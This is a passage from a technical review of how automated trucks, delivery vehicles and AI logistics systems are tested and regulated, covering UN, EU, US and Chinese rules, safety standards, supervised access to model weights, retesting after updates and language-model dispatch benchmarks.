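By the 3/n rule, 60 runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 5%. The runs support the claim on other roads only if the truck stopped because of the palm rather than something else on the track. The planner test examines whether the palm caused the stop, but it can't show that the truck stops in time on a wet road. The manufacturer can reduce the remaining doubt with night tests, or narrow the claim by limiting the truck to daylight.

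Logs also show how close each pass came to a failure. If the truck recognised the palm only 0.2 seconds before it would have been too late to stop, 60 passes are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Internal evidence is most valuable for claims about backup systems. Suppose a truck's camera and lidar each miss 1 worker in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same worker once in a million encounters, and a road test would need about 3 million encounters without a joint miss to support that figure. But both detectors may have been trained on labels that left out partly hidden workers, which could make them miss the same people. If lidar misses 10% of the workers that the camera misses, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. With separate logs from the two detectors, evaluators could detect this overlap after about 100,000 encounters, which would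 include roughly 100 camera misses and 10 joint misses. They would also need an independent record of where the workers stood.

### The UN rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two parallel texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

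Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a shorter estimate of about a month.

Both texts require a safety level at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver", but they contain few fixed tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation set no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely less on pass/fail criteria than on the company's safety management system,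 its safety case, and monitoring after sale.

This leaves the manufacturer to choose most of the evidence. An authority reviews the safety case and, as Sidley describes, may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests, which could presumably include the planner test above. However, neither Sidley nor Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists weights or activations among what a manufacturer must hand over.

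The rules on access to logs are more specific. Each vehicle must store safety-related data that investigators can retrieve in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it. Manufacturers must also report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

Much of that monitoring will concern behaviour. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested possible warning signs on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. An authority can use such indicators to detect that a fleet is becoming more dangerous, but not to identify the component responsible.

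The drafters are still working on how assessors should apply the rules. A British paper from September 2026 found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. In October, a Japanese paper listed three problems with end-to-end models: limited visibility into their decisions, difficulty in reproducing results, and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident. Japan proposes first agreeing on the problems and then considering whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. This work could lead to an amendment on access to internals, but none of the papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises contains a draft of one.

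### The European Union

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. According to its recitals, these systems are too complex to assess through performance tests alone, so the regulation also requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and its validation results, especially those from simulation, and the manufacturer later reports data from vehicles in use. The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021) included an outline of the software architecture and an explanation of how the system implements its driving logic. Those documents would show an assessor how the vehicle's modules connect, but not what its neural networks had learned.

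The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply later than planned. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Neither date binds the truck maker directly, because the Act applies to safety components in motor vehicles only through the vehicle approval rules. The timing for the truck depends on when the Commission amends the delegated and implementing acts that, as Fernández Llorca et al. point out, contain the detailed requirements for automated driving.

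Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turned the Act's duties into practical checks. They distinguish controls, such as reviewing documents, from tests, and sort both by whether they examine the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. For technical robustness they list seven checks, including fault injection and attempts to attack the system. Only one of the seven targets the model itself, by comparing its confidence with its accuracy. A company could complete this part of the list without examining the network's internals, although the researchers don't intend the list to be exhaustive.

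### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which is easier to achieve for a braking distance than for an argument about a neural network. Sidley reported that, as of March 2026, no federal regulation dealt specifically with automated driving systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over these systems and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

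NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long public consultation on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, roadworks and advanced testing methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Federal officials do not routinely see a driving system's internals before it is sold. After sale, they receive incident reports, which NHTSA sought approval in 2026 to continue collecting for three years in a shorter form. Investigators can learn much more after a crash. When an Uber automated vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the NTSB used the system's object classifications and predicted paths to reconstruct what happened.

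### China

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, replaces a voluntary one from 2024. Level 4 systems need no human to take over within their operating conditions. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, mentions earlier conditional approvals for Level 3 systems.

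Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests during development. IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes the text published in March, says the assessment methods include reviewing the safety case and testing the vehicle. An assessor would therefore see documents and the vehicle's behaviour, but neither account mentions access to model weights or activations.

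The standard also addresses the danger of stopping in the wrong place. A Level 3 vehicle whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Stopping in a safe place is a better target than stopping as quickly as possible, but an evaluator still needs the fault log to check whether the failure made the roadside unsafe.

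On 25 June 2026, China's Ministry of Transport issued separate guidance supporting a testing system that combines simulation, closed tracks and public roads, with requirements suited to different vehicles and uses. It encourages developers to build AI tools that generate rare, extreme scenarios, verify safety boundaries and test for hazards that arise without a fault. An accompanying action plan, which the ministry announced the same day, calls for the development and testing of end-to-end driving models. The guidance doesn't make the testing tools compulsory, and it doesn't mention model internals.

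### A three-stage method from China

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Assessment Method for AI-Powered Automated Driving Systems*, use the same three kinds of test but add checks inside the system. One of the authors works at a centre under China's industry ministry, and the other three at companies. Their method follows the system through three stages:

1. During design and development, the manufacturer sets safety requirements for the AI, selects training data, and tests the component, the driving system and the whole vehicle. It also checks how far the model's outputs can be trusted and traces causal links between inputs and outputs.
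2. During testing and evaluation, the vehicle goes through simulation, track and road tests. Assessors also review the choice of architecture, the training process, and differences between the training environment and real roads.
3. During operation, the manufacturer monitors whether the system stays within its ODD, produces abnormal outputs or contributes to accidents. Depending on the cause of a problem, it may retrain the model, change the ODD or restrict the system's use.

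When a test fails at any stage, the manufacturer first judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the manufacturer looks for the cause in the network's layers and nodes, gaps in the training data, and wrong inputs from other components. If a truck crosses despite a raised palm, for example, the ministry's scenario tools could produce more versions of the failure, and Chen and colleagues' analysis could help explain it.

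The method is a framework, and no experiment shows that it finds more faults than ordinary testing. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to set numerical limits on remaining risk for every kind of AI in a driving system. If the system fails its requirements, the manufacturer may redefine them. This is reasonable when a requirement was badly written, but it could also turn a failure into a pass. If the truck had to recognise a palm at 40 metres but managed only 25, and the manufacturer lowered the requirement to match, an assessor should see both numbers, the reason for the change, and new evidence that the truck can stop within 25 metres.

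### What an outside evaluator sees

| Rules | Behaviour | Design documents | Logs | Weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Track, road and simulation results | Safety case and safety management system | Stored vehicle data and event reports | No stated routine access, but authorities may require more tests |
| EU approval law | Performance tests | Safety concept and validation results | Data reported from vehicles in use | None mentioned in the recitals |
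| US federal rules | Checks against general vehicle standards | No required safety case | Incident reports, and more in an investigation | No routine access |
| China's GB 44721-2026 (from July 2027) | Conformity tests | Safety case | Details not given in the public summaries | None mentioned in the public summaries |

The EU, UN and Chinese rules already involve some white-box evaluation in the wide sense, because assessors examine design documents. However, the rules do not clearly require tests of the trained network's internal workings. This gap matters less for a truck with modular software, whose intermediate outputs are readable, than for one with an end-to-end model.

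### What the technical standards add

Manufacturers also cite technical standards in their safety cases. Four of them cover different causes of harm:

| Standard | Contribution | White-box evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults in electronics and software | Requires measurement of code coverage in software units |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a system that has no fault but performs inadequately, and foreseeable misuse | Permits it, and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer |
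| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components throughout their life, including their data | Requires evidence about data, but prescribes no particular test of activations |
| UL 4600 | Contents and independent assessment of a safety case for an autonomous product | Requires the case to address machine learning, but leaves the methods open |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a frozen camera, while ISO 21448 covers errors that occur when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a network mistaking a raised palm for a wave. Code coverage is the clearest white-box requirement but the least useful for a neural network, because a handful of images can run all of the network's code, as the *DeepXplore* experiment showed.

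ISO/PAS 8800 is more relevant to the network, and Chen and colleagues based much of their method on a draft of it. But none of the four standards specifies how strongly a palm feature must affect the path, or what probe result counts as a pass.

### The case for outside access

A manufacturer that chooses which evidence to submit can favour flattering results, even unintentionally. Suppose its engineers run 20 independent internal tests, each with a 5% probability of a favourable result by chance alone. The probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the safety case includes only that result, it will badly mislead the assessor. An outsider who can rerun the tests, or at least see all 20 results, can correct for this.

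The International Transport Forum wants public authorities or vetted third parties to be able to verify how companies acquire and process their data. It also recommends that developers open their training data to checks for bias, errors and contamination. For the truck, such a check could show that every waving worker in the recordings stood near a vehicle that was already crossing.

Truck makers may also need white-box access to the driving systems they buy. A British proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell one system to several manufacturers without repeating every assessment. The proposal lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. If the supplier withholds information, the manufacturer might not know why its truck made a driving error.

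There are serious objections to giving outsiders the network itself:

- **Trade secrecy.** The weights contain the result of years of data collection and training. A competitor with a copy could reuse them or study the system's strengths.
- **Security.** With the weights, an attacker can calculate gradients and design a patch that misleads the cameras. One leak could affect every truck with that version.
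- **Cost.** Evaluators need suitable computers, a working copy of the software and help from the developer's engineers. They may need all three again after an update.
- **Expertise.** The International Transport Forum notes that the relevant skills are concentrated in the private sector. An authority that receives billions of activations but has nobody to interpret them gains very little.

The last objection is stronger because the methods are immature. The features that Gagvani and colleagues tested often failed to influence braking in the expected direction, and refusing approval on such evidence alone would be hard to defend. But an unexplained internal result is a good reason to order another test, on a track or in simulation, which can resolve the question.

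### Supervised access

Evaluators don't usually need the weights to leave the company, and keeping them there avoids most of the secrecy and security problems. UN Regulation 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, already takes a similar approach to documents. The manufacturer keeps certain confidential analysis material but must open it to inspection, for instance at its own engineering site.

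The same arrangement could work for a network:

1. The manufacturer freezes the software and records a digital fingerprint of the weights, which the authority later compares with the version in the trucks.
2. The evaluator then chooses the scenes and the internal tests, so that nobody can adjust the network to suit them.
3. The tests run on the manufacturer's computers while the evaluator watches. They include controls with known answers, such as a network whose palm feature someone has deliberately disabled.
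4. The evaluator takes away the results and an agreed record of the tests, but no weights.

This is weaker than free access because the evaluator depends on the manufacturer's equipment and has little time to investigate unexpected results. The controls help, because a test that fails to detect the disabled feature is evidence of a problem with the setup.

Access can also increase in stages. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, an outside assessor normally works from documents and datasets. It can access the trained model and its parameters after a reasoned request, if other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. That procedure doesn't apply directly to trucks, but vehicle authorities could adopt a similar one, starting with the safety case and the logs, then asking for supervised tests of the network if an important claim remained unexplained.

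### What to retest after an update

An approval covers a particular version of the software. Sandhu and colleagues explain that the UN rules assume a vehicle won't change its own driving behaviour by learning on the road. Retraining the model creates a new version. According to a UN document on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the developer must then verify and validate the system again, have it reassessed, and release it under the controls in UN Regulation 156 on software updates.

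How much testing this involves depends on the change:

| Change to the truck | What may carry over | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New format for fault logs | Driving results, if the driving software is identical | Logging, and any effect on the computer's speed |
| Higher priority for workers' signals | Tests of perception alone | Rule conflicts, and complete drives through roadworks |
| Retrained perception network | Tests of brakes and steering hardware | Perception, confidence scores, and every module that uses its outputs |
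| Retrained end-to-end model | Tests of brakes and steering hardware | All driving behaviour |

Retraining the perception network may change how the planner behaves, even if the planner's code stays the same. If the new network estimates that workers are two metres further away than the old one did, the planner will brake later.

An update can reduce the total number of failures while introducing new ones. Suppose the old version failed 40 of 10,000 simulated scenes and the new one fails 30. If both versions fail in only 12 of the same scenes, the update fixed 28 failures and introduced 18. The evaluator should examine those 18 before accepting the update, since they might all involve raised palms. The evaluator should also include some scenes the developer hasn't seen, since the developer may have trained the network on the old ones.

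Internal evidence goes out of date faster than behavioural tests. Engineers can test every version of a model on the same roadworks scene, but after retraining they have to repeat the work on probes and features and recalculate the thresholds for alarms and uncertainty. That makes white-box testing expensive for a company that updates its trucks' software every few weeks.

The Netherlands has proposed that authorities audit a company's system for managing data, training, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the aim is to avoid approving every model update again. This seems sensible for small changes with a good record of testing. It is riskier for a retrained driving network, because a company can follow its procedures and still miss a fault. Some of the reported incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses happened after the company had finished installing its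 correction. An authority could rely on audits for routine updates but still require supervised tests whenever the driving network changes or an update is meant to repair a dangerous fault.

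## Use in freight and logistics

Logistics companies use AI to move goods and to plan their movement. An automated truck or container crane can injure someone within a second of making a mistake. A program that forecasts demand, assigns drivers or recommends a route does harm only when a person or another machine acts on its output, so there is usually time to check that output first.

### Which logistics systems are high-risk

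| System | Usual result of a mistake | When it could seriously harm someone |
|---|---|---|
| Automated truck or delivery vehicle | Collision, blocked road | In ordinary operation |
| Warehouse robot or crane | Damaged goods, stoppage | Whenever people work nearby |
| Dispatch software | Late delivery | It gives a tired driver another trip, or puts incompatible chemicals in one container |
| Route planner | Delay, wasted fuel | It sends a fuel tanker through a tunnel closed to dangerous goods |
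| Demand forecast | Shortage or surplus | The missing goods are medicines |

In their October 2026 review, *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues write that freight and supply-chain software typically does harm through errors that spread along the chain and cause large financial losses. They also warn that delivery software may give poorer neighbourhoods worse service. An evaluator can detect this unfairness by comparing delivery times between districts, without access to the model's activations.

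The risk therefore depends on the use as much as on the software. The same forecasting model might be harmless when it orders garden chairs and dangerous when it orders insulin. To decide, an evaluator can follow an output to the first point at which it could injure someone, and ask who or what would stop it before then. (Whether the system also counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act is a separate question, with the conditions described at the start.)

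### Tests of delivery vehicles

The Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport's 2024 trial method has 19 groups of tests, from traffic lights to attacks on the vehicle's data connections. The vehicle drives empty, on a dry road in daylight, at no more than 15 km/h, and attempts each scenario once. If it fails one item, it fails the whole assessment, though the company can adjust the vehicle and try again.

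One of these tests directly grades an intermediate output, that of the vehicle's perception system. The vehicle drives through a junction with pedestrians, bicycles and cars around it. It fails if the perception system misclassifies an object, misses one in plain view or gets an object's position wrong, even if the vehicle drives perfectly. This is white-box evaluation in the wide sense. The method sets no tolerance for position errors, so the assessor has to decide whether an error of 20 centimetres counts.

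The method also includes fault injection. An engineer shuts down one of the vehicle's software processes while it is driving, and the vehicle must detect the fault, stop and switch on its hazard lights. In the sensor test, an assessor covers a sensor with a cardboard box or disconnects it before the vehicle sets off. The vehicle passes if it detects the fault and does not start normally, but this doesn't show what it would do if the sensor failed halfway across a junction. Assessors also review design documents, but only for cybersecurity.

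A newer standard, the Jiangsu Automobile Industry Association's *Safety test specification for driverless delivery equipment* (2025), took effect on 25 January 2026. It covers faster vehicles and relies more on behaviour:

| | Beijing | Jiangsu |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 15 km/h | 40 km/h on the road, 20 km/h in cycle lanes |
| Runs of each scenario | 1 | 3, or 2 if both succeed |
| Perception | Errors in class or position fail the vehicle | Testers record it, but mostly judge the driving |
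| Faults and disturbances | Stopped process, covered sensor, lost position or remote-control signal | Broken traffic light, jammed satellite navigation |
| Records | Vehicle state, video and perceived objects, kept for at least a year | Similar test records, plus data from 90 seconds before an accident to 30 seconds after it, kept for at least a year |

The Jiangsu tests vary a lot in difficulty. In one test, a pedestrian suddenly steps out 50 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h. If the vehicle reacts within one second and brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 42 metres to stop.

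The broken traffic light is a much harder test. The light fails when the vehicle is 20 metres from the stop line, again travelling at 40 km/h. The vehicle must raise an alarm and correctly report the type of failure within 1.5 seconds, and if the light has gone dark, it must also stop before the line. At that speed it would travel almost 17 metres in 1.5 seconds, so it could not stop in time if it waited for the full diagnosis before braking. The log should therefore show that braking began before the diagnosis was complete.

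One or two successful runs of a scenario can't show that failures are rare. The records may be more useful than the pass results, especially if they show how early the vehicle detected each hazard. For routine monitoring, the Jiangsu standard lists position, speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles in the cycle lane. The list omits object classifications, which were essential for explaining the Tempe crash, although the standard also applies parts of a national standard on data recorders.

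### Automated trucks

Success with a delivery vehicle is weak evidence about a heavy truck. A 40-tonne truck at 90 km/h has 1,440 times the kinetic energy of a one-tonne delivery vehicle at 15 km/h.

Automated trucks already carry commercial freight. In July, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the American company Aurora was expanding its driverless operations. In August, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that California had begun to permit tests of heavy automated trucks. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive approval, and the Teamsters, a labour union, sued the state's motor vehicle department over the rules. An evaluator needs a truck's test results and logs to judge its driving, since a permit or a paying customer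 shows only that the truck is in use.

For freight, those logs should include the vehicle weight the planner used. Suppose a truck weighs 40 tonnes but its planner uses a weight of 20. If the brakes apply the force calculated for 20 tonnes, the truck slows at 2 metres per second squared instead of 4, and its braking distance from 90 km/h doubles from 78 to 156 metres. A track test with an empty trailer would not reveal the fault. An evaluator could raise the weight in the software, rerun the planner and check that it starts braking earlier.

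An automated truck's planner may get the weight of its load from a shipping document. If someone in the dispatch office mistypes the weight, this can cause a braking error on the motorway, so an evaluation of the truck may have to include the software that assigned its load.

### Tracing a dispatch plan to its documents

*Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) groups more than 60 studies by whether the language model formulates the problem, designs the solution method or coordinates the software. In the example here, a language model reads the documents and proposes a load, and a solver (a program that searches for the cheapest plan within fixed constraints) chooses the truck.

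A company has to deliver drums of flammable solvent to a port by 16:00. The trip takes four hours of driving. All the details are invented:

| Truck | Cost | Driver's remaining hours | Permit for flammable liquids | Arrival | Solver's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500 | 6 | Yes | 15:00 | Chosen |
| B | €420 | 7 | No | 14:30 | Rejected, no permit |
| C | €380 | 3 | Yes | 15:30 | Rejected, too few hours |
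| D | €350 | 8 | Yes | 17:00 | Rejected, too late |

The solver chose the most expensive truck, and the evaluator wants to know whether it had to. The first step is to trace each constraint to its source:

| Constraint | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The load is a flammable liquid | The shipper's dangerous-goods declaration | Compare the model's entry with the line it came from |
| The truck needs a permit | The transport law and the permit register | Try a permit that expired yesterday |
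| The driver has enough hours | The law on driving hours and the driver's record | Recalculate the remaining hours |
| The load must arrive by 16:00 | The customer's order | Look for a later change to the order |

The evaluator then removes the declaration and runs the system again. A safe system would hold the load and request the missing document. Suppose the language model instead treats the drums as ordinary freight. The solver correctly enforces every constraint it receives, but these no longer include a permit, so it picks truck B and saves €80. The new plan shows that the declaration mattered, but the plan changed for the wrong reason, because the system treated missing evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

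The plan might also stay the same. If the model recognised the solvent from its name on the invoice, keeping truck A would be a sensible precaution, but the log should say that the hazard class is a guess. If the model keeps truck A because this customer's loads always go on truck A, the declaration never had any influence. Further changes can separate these explanations:

| Change | Correct result | Warning sign |
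|---|---|---|
| Replace the declaration with one for a harmless detergent, and change the invoice to match | Truck B | Still truck A |
| Remove truck A's permit | No valid plan, with the missing permit named | Any truck |
| Correct driver C's remaining hours from 3 to 5 | Truck C | Still truck A |
| Move the deadline to 18:00 | Truck D | Still truck A |
| Remove an old fuel receipt | Truck A | Any other truck |

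The test works here because each rejected truck breaks exactly one constraint. If truck B were also late, dropping the permit rule would not change the plan, just as the oncoming van hid the effect of the raised palm in the earlier test of traffic rules. The evaluator would then need the solver's list of broken constraints for each truck.

In some systems, the language model also writes the constraints. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Automatic Routing Solver, in which language-model agents turn a user's requirements into small programs that check and score each plan. These programs are a convenient intermediate output because an evaluator can read and test them on trucks with known faults.

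When two candidate plans both break constraints, the Automatic Routing Solver ranks the one with the smaller violation higher. This helps the search move towards a valid plan, but it is dangerous if the search ends before finding one. If truck A's permit is removed, for example, the least bad plan might have a driver work one hour over the legal limit. A separate program should therefore block any plan that still breaks a legal constraint from being dispatched.

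A company might also ask a language model to repair a planning problem that has no valid solution. The easiest repair is to delete the permit rule. *OptiRepair* (2026), a benchmark of 284 faulty supply-chain models, includes a suitable safeguard. After a first phase of up to 20 steps, a second phase checks whether the result is rational. In the solvent example, that check should include comparing every constraint before and after the repair.

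### Whether a language model knows the rules

The solvent then travels by ship, where the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code applies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,678 questions about the Code. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 95.8% on the multiple-choice questions, weighted by their importance for safety. People who had just taken a training course averaged an estimated 83.8%.

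The same model scored only 36.8% when asked which section of the Code contained the answer. This matters for constraint tracing because a model's answer can give the right rule but the wrong source. A dispatch system should therefore retrieve the passage and store it with the plan, so that nobody has to rely on the source the model gives.

The model was also weaker on the details that keep dangerous cargo apart. It always identified the main hazard class correctly, but it got only 51.5% of the codes for special stowage conditions right, and 79.2% of the groups used to separate incompatible substances. In the solvent example, it would probably identify a flammable liquid but might place the drums beside a substance that reacts with it. Thomas and colleagues point out that a mistake in packing a container remains a problem at the terminal, on the ship and during unloading.

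The researchers tested the models in April and May 2026 without giving them the Code or web search. Newer models with access to the text may do much better. An evaluator can compare a language model with the rule-based programs that shipping companies widely use for these checks. The comparison has to use the same edition of the Code for both, because a new edition takes effect on 1 January 2027 and companies may follow either that edition or the current one during that year.

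### The draft guide to evaluating logistics models

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *Evaluation Guide for International Logistics Supply Chains Large Model*, a draft from 2026, covers language models that advise on shipping, customs, warehousing and supply chains. Its example scoring scheme has five parts:

| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| General abilities, including planning and the use of tools | 10% |
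| Safety and values | 10% |
| Risk control | 20% |
| Professional knowledge | 40% |
| Support for business tasks | 20% |

Single-choice, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions make up 90% of the marks, and written answers the other 10%. A score of 80 or more earns an A.

Evaluators following the guide grade answers and don't need weights, activations, training data or logs of a model's decisions, so none of this is white-box evaluation. They could inspect the individual steps when testing planning or tool use, but the guide doesn't require it. *SupChain-Bench* (2026) focuses more on tool use, testing it together with domain knowledge on tasks ranging from cancelling an order to carrying out a delivery.

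The example weights also let a model earn a high overall score despite a serious weakness. A model that scores 90 in four parts and 40 in risk control gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80, which is still an A. The draft says developers can adjust the weights for a particular use. For dangerous goods, a minimum score in risk control would be safer than a larger weight, because a model could not then offset poor risk control with high scores in other areas, such as knowledge of customs duties.

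### Logistics agents under disruption

A good score on questions also doesn't show that a model will act well when a supplier fails or a port closes. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested how a language model acts in a simulation of an electronics importer. Every week for 26 weeks, the model read reports on stock, demand, freight prices and port delays, recorded its assessment of the situation, and placed an order. Six kinds of problem could occur without the model being told, including a failing supplier, a congested port and a closed canal.

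The researchers ran four models through the same 50 sequences of events, 200 runs in total. They compared each model's costs with those of two programs. A simple ordering rule ignored all the warning signs. A reference program received the same reports as the model, calculated the probability of each hidden problem, and chose the cheapest action over about 200 simulated futures. The skill score places the model's cost C between the two:

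$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the simple rule costs $10,000, the reference program $6,000 and the model $8,000, the model's skill is 0.5. A model that costs more than the simple rule has negative skill.

All four models recognised 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their skill scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two of them did worse overall than the rule that ignored the warnings, even though they recognised the problems slightly faster than the other two.

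Some models did too little even after a correct diagnosis. In the scenarios with long port delays, 34% to 43% of the weeks with a correct diagnosis still ended with the importer out of stock. It makes sense to keep ordering during a delay because the goods arrive just as it ends, though many people would stop until the port cleared. Other models spent too much on preventing shortages. Flying in a unit cost $15 and a missed sale cost $20, so if an unsold unit is worthless, air freight saves money on average only when the chance of otherwise missing the sale exceeds 75%.

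The weekly explanations make this experiment useful for white-box evaluation. An evaluator who saw only the costs might have tried to improve the models' ability to detect problems, when their main weakness was in responding to them. But the written diagnosis may not have determined the order, as the experiments on driving models showed. The evaluator could check by changing "the port is congested" to "the port is clear" in the explanation and seeing whether the order changes. The reference program also had an advantage, because it knew the exact probabilities built into the simulation, while the models had only a description in words.

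Amar (2026) found in *MANGO Arena* that the test itself can mislead. Four language-model agents each ran one company in a simulated supply chain for 12 periods, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant. A program blocked and recorded any order that exceeded a truck's capacity, a factory's capacity or the company's cash. No model committed more than 7 real violations in 288 decisions, though the agents knew the program was recording violations.

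The first results also included failures unrelated to the agents' judgement. When a model did not return a usable answer, the software entered an order of zero and logged a violation. This happened in 22 of 288 calls to one model. Anyone who read only the orders would have concluded that the model had decided to stop buying. Amar changed the logs to record failed calls separately.

Even without failed calls, repeating a game could change the result greatly. Amar measured the ratio of variation in each company's orders to variation in customer demand. With the same model, settings and demand, the supplier's ratio was 8 in one run and 134 in the next. Small differences in early orders grew as they passed along the chain. An evaluator who removes a document from a dispatch system and sees a different plan should first check how often the plan changes with nothing removed.

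### Evidence from real operations

Both disruption experiments were entirely simulated, but other studies combine real data with generated events. *Learning to recover* (2026) tests a log-truck rerouting method on 20 weekly planning problems from an industrial partner's operations. The paper describes its generated disruptions as a stress test, not a model of how often such incidents occur.

*Recent Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Logistics* (Ban, 2026) compared the evidence behind 18 studies published since 2024. Sixteen reported no test in live operations, and it was unclear whether the other two had one. Forecasting studies more often used real records, since researchers can compare a forecast with what happened. Studies of routing and warehouse robots relied more on simulation, because records don't show what would have happened if, for example, a truck had taken another road.

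| Evidence | What is real | What is simulated or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing and Jiangsu vehicle tests | The vehicle and its sensors | Testers stage most of the hazards |
| Thomas and colleagues | Training questions and the list of dangerous goods | No shipment depends on the answers |
| *Learning to recover* | The partner's weekly transport data | The disruptions |
| A container-storage study in Ban's review | Records from a container terminal | No reported use at the terminal |
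| Deb and Krishnan, and Amar | The language models | The whole supply chain |

In the container study, one of the more convincing examples, a language model standardised untidy cargo descriptions, and a second model used the standardised versions to predict how long each container would stay. The average prediction error fell by 13.88%, and using the predictions to decide where to stack containers cut unnecessary moves by up to 14.68%. An evaluator can inspect the standardised descriptions, which makes it easier to tell whether a bad prediction began with a misread document.

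Cinà and colleagues call research on trustworthy AI for transport and logistics "more fragmented than holistic", because most studies address only one or two qualities, such as privacy or robustness. Of the 12 freight studies in that part of their review, five concern privacy or security, four concern smaller and more efficient models, and three concern fairness. None concerns explainability, the quality an evaluator most needs when tracing a plan to its documents. Cinà and colleagues also found that few studies give details of their verification tools, and that many researchers build their own.

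A company could start to fill this gap by running a dispatch system alongside its human dispatchers for a few months without following its plans. For each disagreement, the company would have the real documents, the solver's list of broken constraints and a dispatcher who could explain the other choice. This trial would be safe and would show how often the system misreads a declaration or overlooks a permit. It can't show how drivers would respond to the system's plans or whether loads would arrive on time under them, so the company would still need a limited live trial, beginning with non-dangerous loads.
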